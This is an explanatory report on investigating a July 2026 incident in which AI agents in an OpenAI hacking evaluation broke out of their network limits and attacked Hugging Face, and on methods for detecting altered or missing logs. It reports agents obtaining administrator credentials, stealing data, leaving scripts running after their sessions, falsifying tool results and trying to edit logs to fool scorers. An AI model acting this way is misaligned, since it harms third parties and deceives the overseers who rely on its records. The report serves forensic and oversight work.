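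Wijk's team used transcripts from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew partly on the team's work for its own report, so the two reports are not independent tests of the question. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The difference between the reports therefore seems to come from how the two groups interpreted much the same evidence.

The agents' reasoning deserves some weight because they put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their chains of thought. However, Wijk's team had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and hundreds of agents may have had different reasons for joining, including a general inclination to help other agents.

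The private benchmark files that the agents downloaded do not establish which aim the agents had. Such files might contain solutions, scoring details or both, so an agent with either aim would have had reason to take them.

Hugging Face's logs offer different evidence about intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agent made to a cloud service used a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agent was exploring what it could do, not trying to break things. But an intruder trying to test its permissions without attracting attention might use the same setting.

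Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. The agents could therefore have lacked destructive intent and still known that they should not have been there.

### Evidence found by outsiders

A security company's monitoring service had collected some of the agents' files during the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored material. The service listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files.

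The service's upload times run from 17:01:52 on July 11 to 01:38:36 on July 12. They fit OpenAI's timeline, in which an agent ran the first confirmed command on a production server at 16:07 on July 11 and agents retrieved stolen credentials from a storage dataset at 17:58. This agreement is useful because the service recorded its times independently of both companies' investigations. But the collection covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and it includes only activity that passed through those two repositories.

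The Swarm traces investigation started from a different kind of record, a public scan of shortened links found in September. The links contained fragments of code. The investigation followed the links and joined the fragments, reconstructing more than 80,000 payloads. One contained a program for examining Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server, which suggested a connection to the attack.

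The authors told Hugging Face about the links on September 21. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads were duplicates of ones it had already found in its own investigation. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but had not known about this list of links, which had remained public for more than two months.

A payload shows what an agent prepared to run, but not whether the payload ran or succeeded. Hugging Face's confirmation makes it much more likely that at least some of these payloads reached its systems. The new evidence also added details to the published account. For example, *Swarm traces* reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation. That search is consistent with both explanations of their motive.

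### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had evidence of similar behaviour before July. On May 26, WebCache's log recorded agents writing to Hugging Face, 46 days before they first obtained data from its production servers. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. OpenAI has not linked the May activity to the later intrusion, but that activity could have served as a warning because it showed that agents could get past their network limits and make changes on another company's platform.

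A more specific warning followed on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected an agent searching the research network for accessible services. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

Responders apparently did not know how much access the agents had. OpenAI's later reconstruction shows that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, the day before the alert. Responders found evidence of this access only on July 5, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, OpenAI had rebuilt it, withdrawn the shared credential and blocked the weakness that the agents had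 used.

The server's records showed three further attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, all of which failed. In its report, OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8. Later that day they set up a new message board.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. But the responders on June 27 had already identified the board. People in different parts of the company had seen different signs, and those who could have ordered a broader response did not put them together. This, rather than a lack of records, was the main failure. The repairs of July 5 and 6 addressed one weakness in Artifactory but left capable agents with the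 same kind of task and another way out.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the categories companies use for safety and security incidents. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation after the June 27 alert if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

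The company also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A test on past transcripts cannot show how well the system would have detected such behaviour before anyone had seen it, or whether the security team would have acted on the alert.

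Some outside criticism has focused on legal responsibility. On August 3, Schneier on Security asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The post compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that its creator also described as an experiment. OpenAI published its report on the earlier warnings on August 26, after the post appeared, so the criticism did not depend on them. The warnings could matter in judging whether OpenAI was careless, because they show what its staff knew before the evaluations resumed.

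Wijk and colleagues could not settle that question. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 onward, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded any assessment of how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The public account of who knew what on May 26, June 27 and July 5 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. To check it, an outside investigator would need the original alerts and the messages responders sent at the time, which OpenAI's report does not reproduce.

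## How can anyone tell whether a log has been altered?

An outside investigator who obtained OpenAI's original alerts and messages would still have to establish that nobody had changed them. Rereading them would rarely be enough, because a careful edit looks like any other text. A more reliable test is to compare the log with a short value computed from it earlier and stored elsewhere.

### Hash chains

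A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a hash of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover unknown data from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the program that writes the log computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash:

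h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Suppose the program that runs Mara's agent keeps a chained log of the rainfall download, and someone later changes the second entry to "download failed". The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters:

| i | Original entry | Stored h(i) | h(i) recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, download started | 7c1e | 7c1e |
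| 2 | 14:02:38, file saved | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | 14:03:05, row count started | 5f20 | e716 |
| 4 | 14:03:20, result reported | d3b7 | 48ca |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes its hash gets 03d8 instead of the stored a94b. If the editor also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash depends on a94b. To remove every mismatch, the editor has to recompute the rest of the chain, which changes the final hash from d3b7 to 48ca. Anyone who kept the original final hash can then tell that the log has changed. The hash does not reveal the original text, so recovering that text requires a copy.

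A hash chain does not detect entries that were false when they were written. If a program logs "file saved" without saving the file, every hash will still match.

Someone can also cut off the end of the log. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if the agent stopped after starting the row count.

Anyone who holds the whole log can rewrite it and recompute its hashes, because the hash function is public and an ordinary computer can compute millions of hashes in seconds. An investigator who has only the rewritten log will find nothing wrong with its hash chain.

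### Keys that the machine erases

In 1998 the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described how to protect existing entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that stores them. Their method adds a secret key that changes after every entry:

1. The machine shares a starting key, A(0), with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For entry j, the machine computes a chained hash. It then uses the current key, A(j), to compute an authentication code for that hash, which nobody can produce without the key.
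3. The machine computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and permanently erases A(j).

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds key A(101) and can compute all later keys. But reversing a hash is impractical, so the intruder cannot recover A(100) or any earlier key. The intruder can delete entries 60 to 100 but cannot write replacements with valid codes. The trusted computer still has A(0) and can use it to compute every key and check every code. If the intruder breaks in before the machine has erased the current key, the intruder could also forge the newest entry.

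The method can also detect a log whose end has been cut off. When the machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so an intruder cannot later create a valid final entry at an earlier point. If the final entry is missing, someone may have cut the log short, but the machine may also have crashed before closing it. The machine also registers each new log with the trusted computer, so an intruder cannot delete the whole file and pretend it never existed.

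No such method can protect entries that the machine writes after the intruder takes control. Kelsey repeated this warning years later in a mailing-list message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted computer doesn't need their scheme, because it can encrypt each entry and send it there immediately.

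The scheme also does not protect against anyone who holds the starting key, because they can compute every later key and rewrite the log. If an AI company runs both the machine and the trusted computer, it can detect changes made by an agent, but outsiders have no protection against changes made by the company.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines can make their logs harder to rewrite by recording one another's hashes. If machine A logs machine B's latest hash at noon, anyone who later rewrites B's morning entries also has to alter A's log to hide the change. This helps most when different people control the machines.

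### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain can require a lot of data. To prove that an entry belongs to a chain with a known final hash, the log's holder has to supply enough data to recompute every later hash. In a log of 1.2 million entries, about the number in OpenAI's copy of the agents' message board, an entry has on average about 600,000 entries after it. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for those entries take up about 19 megabytes.

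A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a log's records in pairs until a single hash, called the tree head, remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. A program hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally combines those two results into the tree head. A change to any record changes the tree head.

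An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. To prove this for record 3, the log's holder supplies the record and two hashes, one for record 4 and one for the pair formed by records 1 and 2. The checker hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, and combines that result with the hash of the first pair. If the final hash matches the known tree head, record 3 is in the log.

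Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a tree with n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For 1.2 million entries:

log₂ 1,200,000 ≈ 20.2, which rounds up to 21

At 32 bytes each, 21 hashes take up 672 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reported a similar saving for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while the paper's prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

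An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in one version of the log. To check that the log's holder has kept the same history between versions, an auditor needs a consistency proof, which shows that a later version contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

Crosby and Wallach illustrate this with a log that grows from three events to seven. The auditor has kept the tree heads of both versions but not the events. The log's holder supplies five hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one each for events 3 and 4, one for events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor uses the first two hashes to recompute the old tree head and all five to recompute the new one. If both match, the first three events are the same in both versions. If the holder had changed event 2 between versions, no set of hashes would have produced both heads.

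An auditor who has checked the new head can discard the old one, so auditing a large log requires little storage. Crosby and Wallach also describe an extension that lets a company delete old events under a retention policy and prove that it removed only those the policy allowed.

The prototype also needs only modest computing power. On one processor core, it handled 1,750 events a second while digitally signing each new version of the log. At that speed, it could have processed 1.2 million entries in about 11 and a half minutes.

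Certificate Transparency applies Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a mistaken or dishonest authority could help someone impersonate a bank. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that let anyone look for suspicious certificates and audit the logs themselves.

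When a log's operator accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same standard, failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log is not working correctly. Because the timestamp is the operator's signed promise to include the certificate, it is useful even if the certificate later disappears from the log.

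### Outside witnesses

A log's operator can still show different versions to different people. It could show one auditor a tree that includes a damaging entry and show another a tree that leaves it out. Each tree would have a valid head, and each auditor would receive valid consistency proofs as that version grew. The auditors would discover the difference only by comparing tree heads.

Crosby and Wallach therefore want anyone who submits an event to pass the resulting tree head to auditors immediately, and they want the auditors to exchange the heads they receive. In later systems, outside parties called witnesses do much of this checking. A witness remembers the last tree head it accepted from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks a consistency proof between the two and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these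 signatures, recommends checking for signatures from enough witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

If the log has n witnesses and people require signatures from at least q of them, any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the groups share at least one witness, so an operator could get two conflicting versions signed only if a shared witness signed both. With only two required signatures, two separate pairs could each sign a different version without any witness breaking the rules. The same problem arises if two auditors rely on entirely different witnesses.

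Witnesses do not need to read the entries. A tree head and a consistency proof reveal roughly how large the log is but not what it contains, so an AI company could have outsiders witness its transcript log without disclosing users' conversations. A witness can also reject a tree head whose timestamp is far from its own clock, but it cannot tell whether an entry was true.

The table compares these methods, assuming that someone outside the operator's control holds the witnessed tree heads:

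| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with erased keys | Witnessed tree heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry and leaves the hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected if a witness had signed a head covering the entry |
| An intruder removes the latest entries | Missed | Detectable because the closing entry is missing | Detected for entries covered by the last signed head |
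| An intruder rewrites the whole log | Missed | Detected for entries made before the intrusion | Detected for entries covered by the last signed head |
| The operator rewrites the whole log | Missed | Missed if the operator has the starting key | Detected for entries covered by the last signed head |
| The program writes a false entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The right-hand column shows why witnesses need to sign often. If they sign once a day, the operator has up to a day to change an entry before a signature commits the operator to one version. Auditors also have to check the log against the signed heads because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

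The same approach can cover other records. The IETF's *RFC 9943* describes a service that registers signed statements about products and issues a receipt for each. Its examples come from software supply chains, but the design does not depend on what the statements contain.

### Logs of logs

A hash can show that a log has changed, but not who changed it. Finding out who changed it may require a log of logs, which is a record about the logging. It may list who read, changed, stopped or exported a log, or it may be a running summary that someone can check the log against.

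PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to keep records of the first type. These must cover all access to audit logs (Requirement 10.2.1.3), as well as the creation of new audit logs and any starting, stopping or pausing of existing ones (Requirement 10.2.1.6). If Mara's log contained nothing between 14:10 and 14:30, but another record showed that an administrator had paused logging at 14:10, the investigator would know whom to question. Without that record, the gap might only mean that the agent was idle. Anthropic's record of staff who open retained conversations serves a similar purpose.

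When a customer turns on log-file validation in AWS CloudTrail, the service creates a digest file every hour. The digest lists the log files delivered in that hour, with a hash of each, and CloudTrail signs it with a private key that the customer does not have. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links the digests into a chain.

If an administrator at the customer's company edits a log file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest, and the administrator cannot sign a new digest. The administrator may be able to delete the digest, since CloudTrail stores it in the customer's own storage by default, but this leaves a gap in the hourly series. The digests are less useful for detecting changes made by AWS itself, which holds the signing key.

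An administrator who can alter a log may also be able to alter the record of who changed it, and any record of changes to that record. If one party controls all of these records, adding another under the same control doesn't solve the problem.

Another log helps only if someone else controls it. If Mara's employer keeps the first log and an outside auditor keeps hourly hashes of it, an intruder at the employer who wants to alter the hashed entries undetected also has to compromise the auditor or get the auditor's help. A second outside auditor adds more protection than ten further logs at the employer. Checking each log against another therefore ends with a party that the investigator is willing to trust. Crosby and Wallach explicitly assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

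Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing one requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder on the network who changed the computer's files could not change the printed copy.

### False tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts

Some of the transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face contain entries that were false from the start. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Another agent tested a command that should have created a file, but the transcript contained a false output and the file did not exist.

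All the cases the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. The team also looked for subtler falsifications, and for agents that had falsified many results to fool the scorer, but found none.

The true number is probably somewhat higher than 96, because the AI classifier that searched the transcripts missed some cases. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified results. The team found them only on its third visit to OpenAI, after following up on that search and running another for tampering.

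A hash chain, a Merkle tree or a witness would not have exposed these false results, because the logging system accurately recorded the false text it received. The transcripts still contained warnings, because agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify a result. A reader who noticed those steps would know to check later results against another record. The agents also could not use this method to read a tool result that the transcript left out, so the transcript still showed the text the model had received.

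Agents also tried to change earlier entries, but the log files they could edit inside the sandbox were separate from the transcripts that Wijk's team studied. Many agents understood this, and some wrote in their reasoning that the files they could reach were probably not the ones a scorer would use.

The team found no successful change to an earlier transcript entry but could not rule one out, since a good enough alteration would leave no trace. It thinks an undetected change is unlikely because it saw only crude tests, and would have expected to find more advanced attempts as well if agents had progressed to tampering that erased its own traces. This argument applies best to the period up to July 13, which the team studied. Agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems between then and July 19.

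OpenAI's report seems to conflict with these findings. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate the models' tool records, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet Wijk's team found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

Both accounts could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed an entry after the logging system stored it. They could also be true if the two groups were describing different runs. OpenAI's sentence appears in a discussion of how its models learned to cheat during training, while the 96 transcripts came from an evaluation. OpenAI's graders and monitors may also use a different record from the one it gave the team, which would make both accounts true.

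If OpenAI meant that no false tool result had reached any log available to a grader or monitor, the accounts are much harder to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues guessed that a grader checking how agents completed their tasks would have used transcripts like the ones the researchers had. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not run such a grader, so the false results could not have misled one there, but this does not show what a monitor would have seen.

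The two published reports do not show which explanation is correct. OpenAI could find out by comparing the 96 transcripts with the records its graders and monitors would have received for the same runs. Until then, it is safer to conclude only that investigators found no changes to stored transcript entries, but that some entries already contained false results when the logging system stored them.

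### The copy of the message board

Whether the agents' message board was altered is a separate question, because agents gained control of its server before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. They had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by July 13. On July 19, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

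Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but saw no attempt succeed. They thought the agents had little reason to alter messages, and that any changes were unlikely to have materially affected the copy. But they had no transcripts from the July 19 compromise, when agents could probably have changed messages fairly easily.

The transcripts provide a partial check. The team randomly sampled 100 messages from the copy and searched for the agents that had written them. It found the exact tool call for 93 and linked another six to an agent or to a script an agent had written. One had no identifiable author. This is good evidence that most messages in the copy were genuine, although with a sample of 100, the share without an identifiable author could be around 5%.

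The check provides little evidence about deleted messages, because a sample from the copy can include only messages that were still on the board on July 20. To look for deletions, an investigator would have to start from the transcripts. If a transcript shows an attempt to post a message that is missing from the copy, that is weak evidence of deletion, since many attempts failed. It would be stronger evidence if a transcript showed an agent reading a message on the board that is missing from the copy.

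This would have been much easier if OpenAI had computed a tree head for the board every hour and stored it where the agents could not reach it. Investigators could then have compared the July 20 copy with the last head saved before agents gained administrator access. A valid consistency proof would have shown that every entry up to that point was unchanged. Investigators could have used later heads to check later entries only if the agents had been unable to interfere with how OpenAI computed those heads.

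Agents also had administrator access to the earlier Artifactory server, so anything they could have changed in the storage that OpenAI preserved from it on July 5 needs support from another record.

### Rerunning the model

Investigators who have no earlier hash of a transcript may still be able to test part of it by running the recorded input through the model again and checking whether that model could plausibly have produced the recorded output. This can reveal that someone has changed the output, or that a provider used a cheaper model than the one it named.

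Regenerating an answer and comparing it with the logged text is an unreliable way to check a log. Models often choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Providers can record the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, but small differences can remain even with the same seed.

These differences arise because computers round the results of calculations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer loses the 1 when it rounds the first sum. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

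In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower, so a provider may not want to use it for ordinary traffic.

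Verification methods therefore compare one token at a time. The checker gives the model the recorded input and the recorded output up to a certain point, then compares what the model would produce next with the next recorded token. A small difference at one token does not carry over into later comparisons, because the checker always continues from the recorded text.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong and colleagues have the provider save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as the model writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker later repeats the calculations and compares the results with the fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences. In their tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, with no false alarms or missed cases.

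Even if a method makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The provider has to save the fingerprints while the model is running, so the method cannot check older transcripts that lack them.

*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a method that needs no such fingerprint. The checker uses the same random seed as the provider and measures how far each recorded token departs from the one that a trusted copy of the model would choose. The team tested the method on a model whose numbers had been reduced to four bits each, a common way to cut costs. With 300 tokens of output, it achieved an AUC above 0.999. This means that, given one random output from the reduced model and one from the proper model, the method would rank the reduced model's output as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time.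 A second method, which does use a fingerprint, achieved the same score with two tokens.

The false-alarm rate depends on where the checker sets the threshold for suspicion, so an AUC alone does not give it. Even at a low rate, most flags can be false when few records have been altered. Suppose a method wrongly flags one genuine transcript in 1,000 and catches every altered one. In a collection of 100,000 transcripts with ten altered ones, it would flag about 110, and about 100 of those would be genuine. Investigators should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence.

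Recomputation checks whether the model's words fit its recorded input, but doesn't check whether that input was true. In the "SPOOFTEST" example, the false result was part of the model's input and the model's next words responded to it, so rerunning the model on that transcript would probably reveal nothing wrong. If someone had instead replaced the result with "REAL" after the run, the model's excited reaction to a successful falsification would no longer fit its input, and recomputation might reveal the edit.

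The method also cannot show that a transcript is the only one the model produced. A company could run the model many times and keep the transcript it liked best, which would still be authentic. Committing to the input and the seed in a witnessed log before the run would make this harder, because the company could no longer choose them after seeing the result.

Recomputation also requires access to the model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. This reduced the risk of another attack, but it also meant nobody could rerun those transcripts unless OpenAI made a copy of the model available in a secure environment.

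## How can anyone tell that records are missing?

Hashes and reruns can test only records that exist. If no system recorded an event, the log's hash chain can still be valid. An investigator whose search finds nothing therefore needs to estimate coverage, the share of relevant events that the records capture, before drawing any conclusion.

### Where gaps come from

| Cause | Example | Where traces may remain |
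|---|---|---|
| The system never logged the event | An assistant opens a file, but its audit log does not name the file | Another system's log |
| The recorder only took samples | A process starts and finishes between two readings | The process's effects, such as a changed file |
| The retention period ended | A provider deletes prompts after 30 days | Totals, such as billing figures |
| A reset erased the record | A container restarts from an earlier state | Systems outside the container |
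| The event went through another channel | Agents use a second message board | That channel's own records, or the agents' transcripts |
| The export left it out | Investigators receive only the transcripts that match a search | The holder's original collection |

The last cause is the easiest to fix because the holder may still have the rest of the records. Deliberate deletion can also leave gaps, but most gaps can be explained without it.

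The records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had gaps from several of these causes. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts they studied lacked a small amount of the agent's activity. Container resets had erased some of it, and some transcripts ended early. The team first calculated that resets had removed 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the message board. It thought this figure overstated the lost activity and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

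The team's copy of the message board came from one part of the storage on Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. Agents had also left messages in at least one other part, in descriptive fields attached to stored files, and in the names of web pages that they had made up and requested. One of these other channels was active about five hours before the main board. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in that period. The estimate excludes files that agents exchanged elsewhere, such as in Hugging Face datasets.

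Investigators can also create gaps when they filter a large collection. The full copy contained about 20 million files and folders, and the team worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with the two letters agents used to mark messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the team then examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication. Without that check, the team would have had to assume every agent followed the naming convention.

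### Numbers, heartbeats and totals

Sequence numbers are the simplest check. If a program numbers its entries and the log jumps from 57 to 61, three entries are missing. But this check can't detect entries missing from the end of the log, and if the counter goes back to 1 after a restart, entries lost in the restart may go unnoticed. If the program filters or samples tool calls before numbering them, the omitted calls leave no gap, so it needs to number every call first.

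Regular "still running" entries, often called heartbeats, help show whether a gap in a log means that the system was idle or that logging failed. Suppose the log from Mara's agent contains nothing between 14:10 and 14:30 except heartbeats, which the logger normally writes every minute. If none are missing, the logger was working and the agent was probably idle. If the heartbeats stop too, the logger or the machine may have failed. A separate timer can keep writing heartbeats after the part of the program that records file accesses has crashed, so heartbeats are more informative if they pass through the same code as ordinary entries.

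An investigator can also compare totals from two sources. Suppose Mara's provider bills her for 1,840,000 tokens in a day, and her transcripts account for 1,610,000. The missing 230,000 tokens, or 12.5% of the tokens billed, could come from a run whose transcript is lost.

They could also come from different ways of counting. Many agent programs send the whole conversation again with every request. If three requests contain 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the provider processes 6,000 input tokens, although the conversation is only 3,000 tokens long. The provider may also charge for reasoning that it returns only as a summary, and its billing day may start at a different hour. Breaking the totals down by hour helps separate these explanations. A difference confined to one hour suggests a missing run, while a steady 12.5% difference every hour suggests different ways of counting.

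Matching totals do not prove that the records are complete, because one missing run and one duplicated run can cancel out. Token totals can also miss activity that an agent sets in motion, such as a script it leaves running that acts without using the model.

### Planted test events and the Copilot gap

None of these checks would reliably reveal a logger that runs normally but leaves out one kind of event. Someone can find that fault by performing a known action and looking for it in the log.

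In July 2025, Zack Korman was trying to generate audit entries to test a product for his employer, a security company, when he found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents although the log did not show that it had accessed the file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives August 17, 2025, as the reported date of Microsoft's fix. Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier.

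Pistachio sells security products and so has a commercial interest in publicising such faults, but others could test the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes asking Copilot to summarise a document. The audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted, and so did a second set of records that Microsoft keeps for compliance.

One successful test is limited evidence. If a log still omitted one access in five, a single test would pass 80% of the time. If each omission were independent, it would take 14 tests to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one:

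1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.956

The tests would also have to cover different kinds of request, because a fault may affect only some of them.

Fixing the logger does not restore the entries it failed to write. If an organisation's audit logs from before the fix show no Copilot access to a confidential file, someone may still have read the file through Copilot. Korman argues that the fault was so easy to trigger by accident that many customers' logs are probably incomplete, but he does not estimate how many accesses are missing.

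A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that the software failed to log certain administrative actions from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, including some that concerned logging itself. An investigator checking the administrative log for changes to an agent's logging could therefore have missed them.

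Organisations can run such tests continuously. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys meant to set off an alert when an intruder touches them.

### METR's test of the Hugging Face transcripts

Investigators who arrive too late to plant tests can check whether the records include events that another record has already established. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack for METR, used messages on the agents' board. Some agent or script must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action that produced it.

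The team first tried this on OpenAI's initial set of about 285 transcripts. It drew 100 random messages, leaving out the encoded files that agents had also posted. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

OpenAI also repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the set. The search had missed some authors who were in the set, so the estimated coverage was higher, at roughly 30%.

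A set of transcripts chosen for signs of the intrusion contained less than a third of the activity related to it. A search for such signs can find only what investigators already know to look for. An agent that helped plan the attack or passed on a tool may never have mentioned any of the search terms.

After the investigators reported that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The team drew another 100 messages at random, this time counting all of them, even those unrelated to the attack. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for 99.

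A binomial interval shows how far these results could differ from the true coverage through the luck of the draw. If the true coverage is p, the probability of tracing exactly k of n messages is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

An exact 95% interval leaves out any p that would make a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% likely. For 99 of 100 messages, the lower limit is the solution to:

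p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.946. The same method gives these intervals:

| Transcripts | What the search found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 3 of 15 authors, in the team's search | 20% | 4–48% |
| First set | 6 of the same 15, in OpenAI's closer search | 40% | 16–68% |
| First set | About 75 of 300 authors, in OpenAI's larger test | 25% | 20–30% |
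| Both sets | 93 of 100 exact actions | 93% | 86–97% |
| Both sets | 99 of 100 likely authors | 99% | 95–100% |

Wijk's team concluded that the agents in its final collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. That is the most likely reading, but the sample alone is also consistent with a figure just under 95%. The team estimated that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, and its separate estimate of the activity lost to resets supports that figure.

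The intervals do not account for search errors. AI agents did the tracing, and the closer search of the first set doubled the number of authors found. The share that a search finds is roughly the true coverage multiplied by the share of available authors that the search recognises. A low result can therefore mean that transcripts are missing, the search is poor, or both. Wrong matches would make coverage look too high.

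The messages that the team could not trace to an exact action help explain the gaps. Three appeared on the board between half an hour and about three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript had ended. The latest came from a script that the agent had left running. Two others came from a single agent during a period whose record was erased by a container reset. That agent later wrote in its reasoning that it had seen messages it didn't remember sending. Investigators can look for similar clues elsewhere, since a later entry may refer to an event whose own record is gone.

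The test also measures coverage of messages, not agents. An agent that posted 500 messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted only one. If the collection lacked 100 agents that had posted one message each, their messages would make up less than 0.2% of the roughly 63,000, and a sample of 100 would probably include none of them. An agent that took part in the attack without posting could not appear in the sample.

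### Estimating what two records both missed

If two records cover the same kind of event, investigators can use the overlap to estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second sample.

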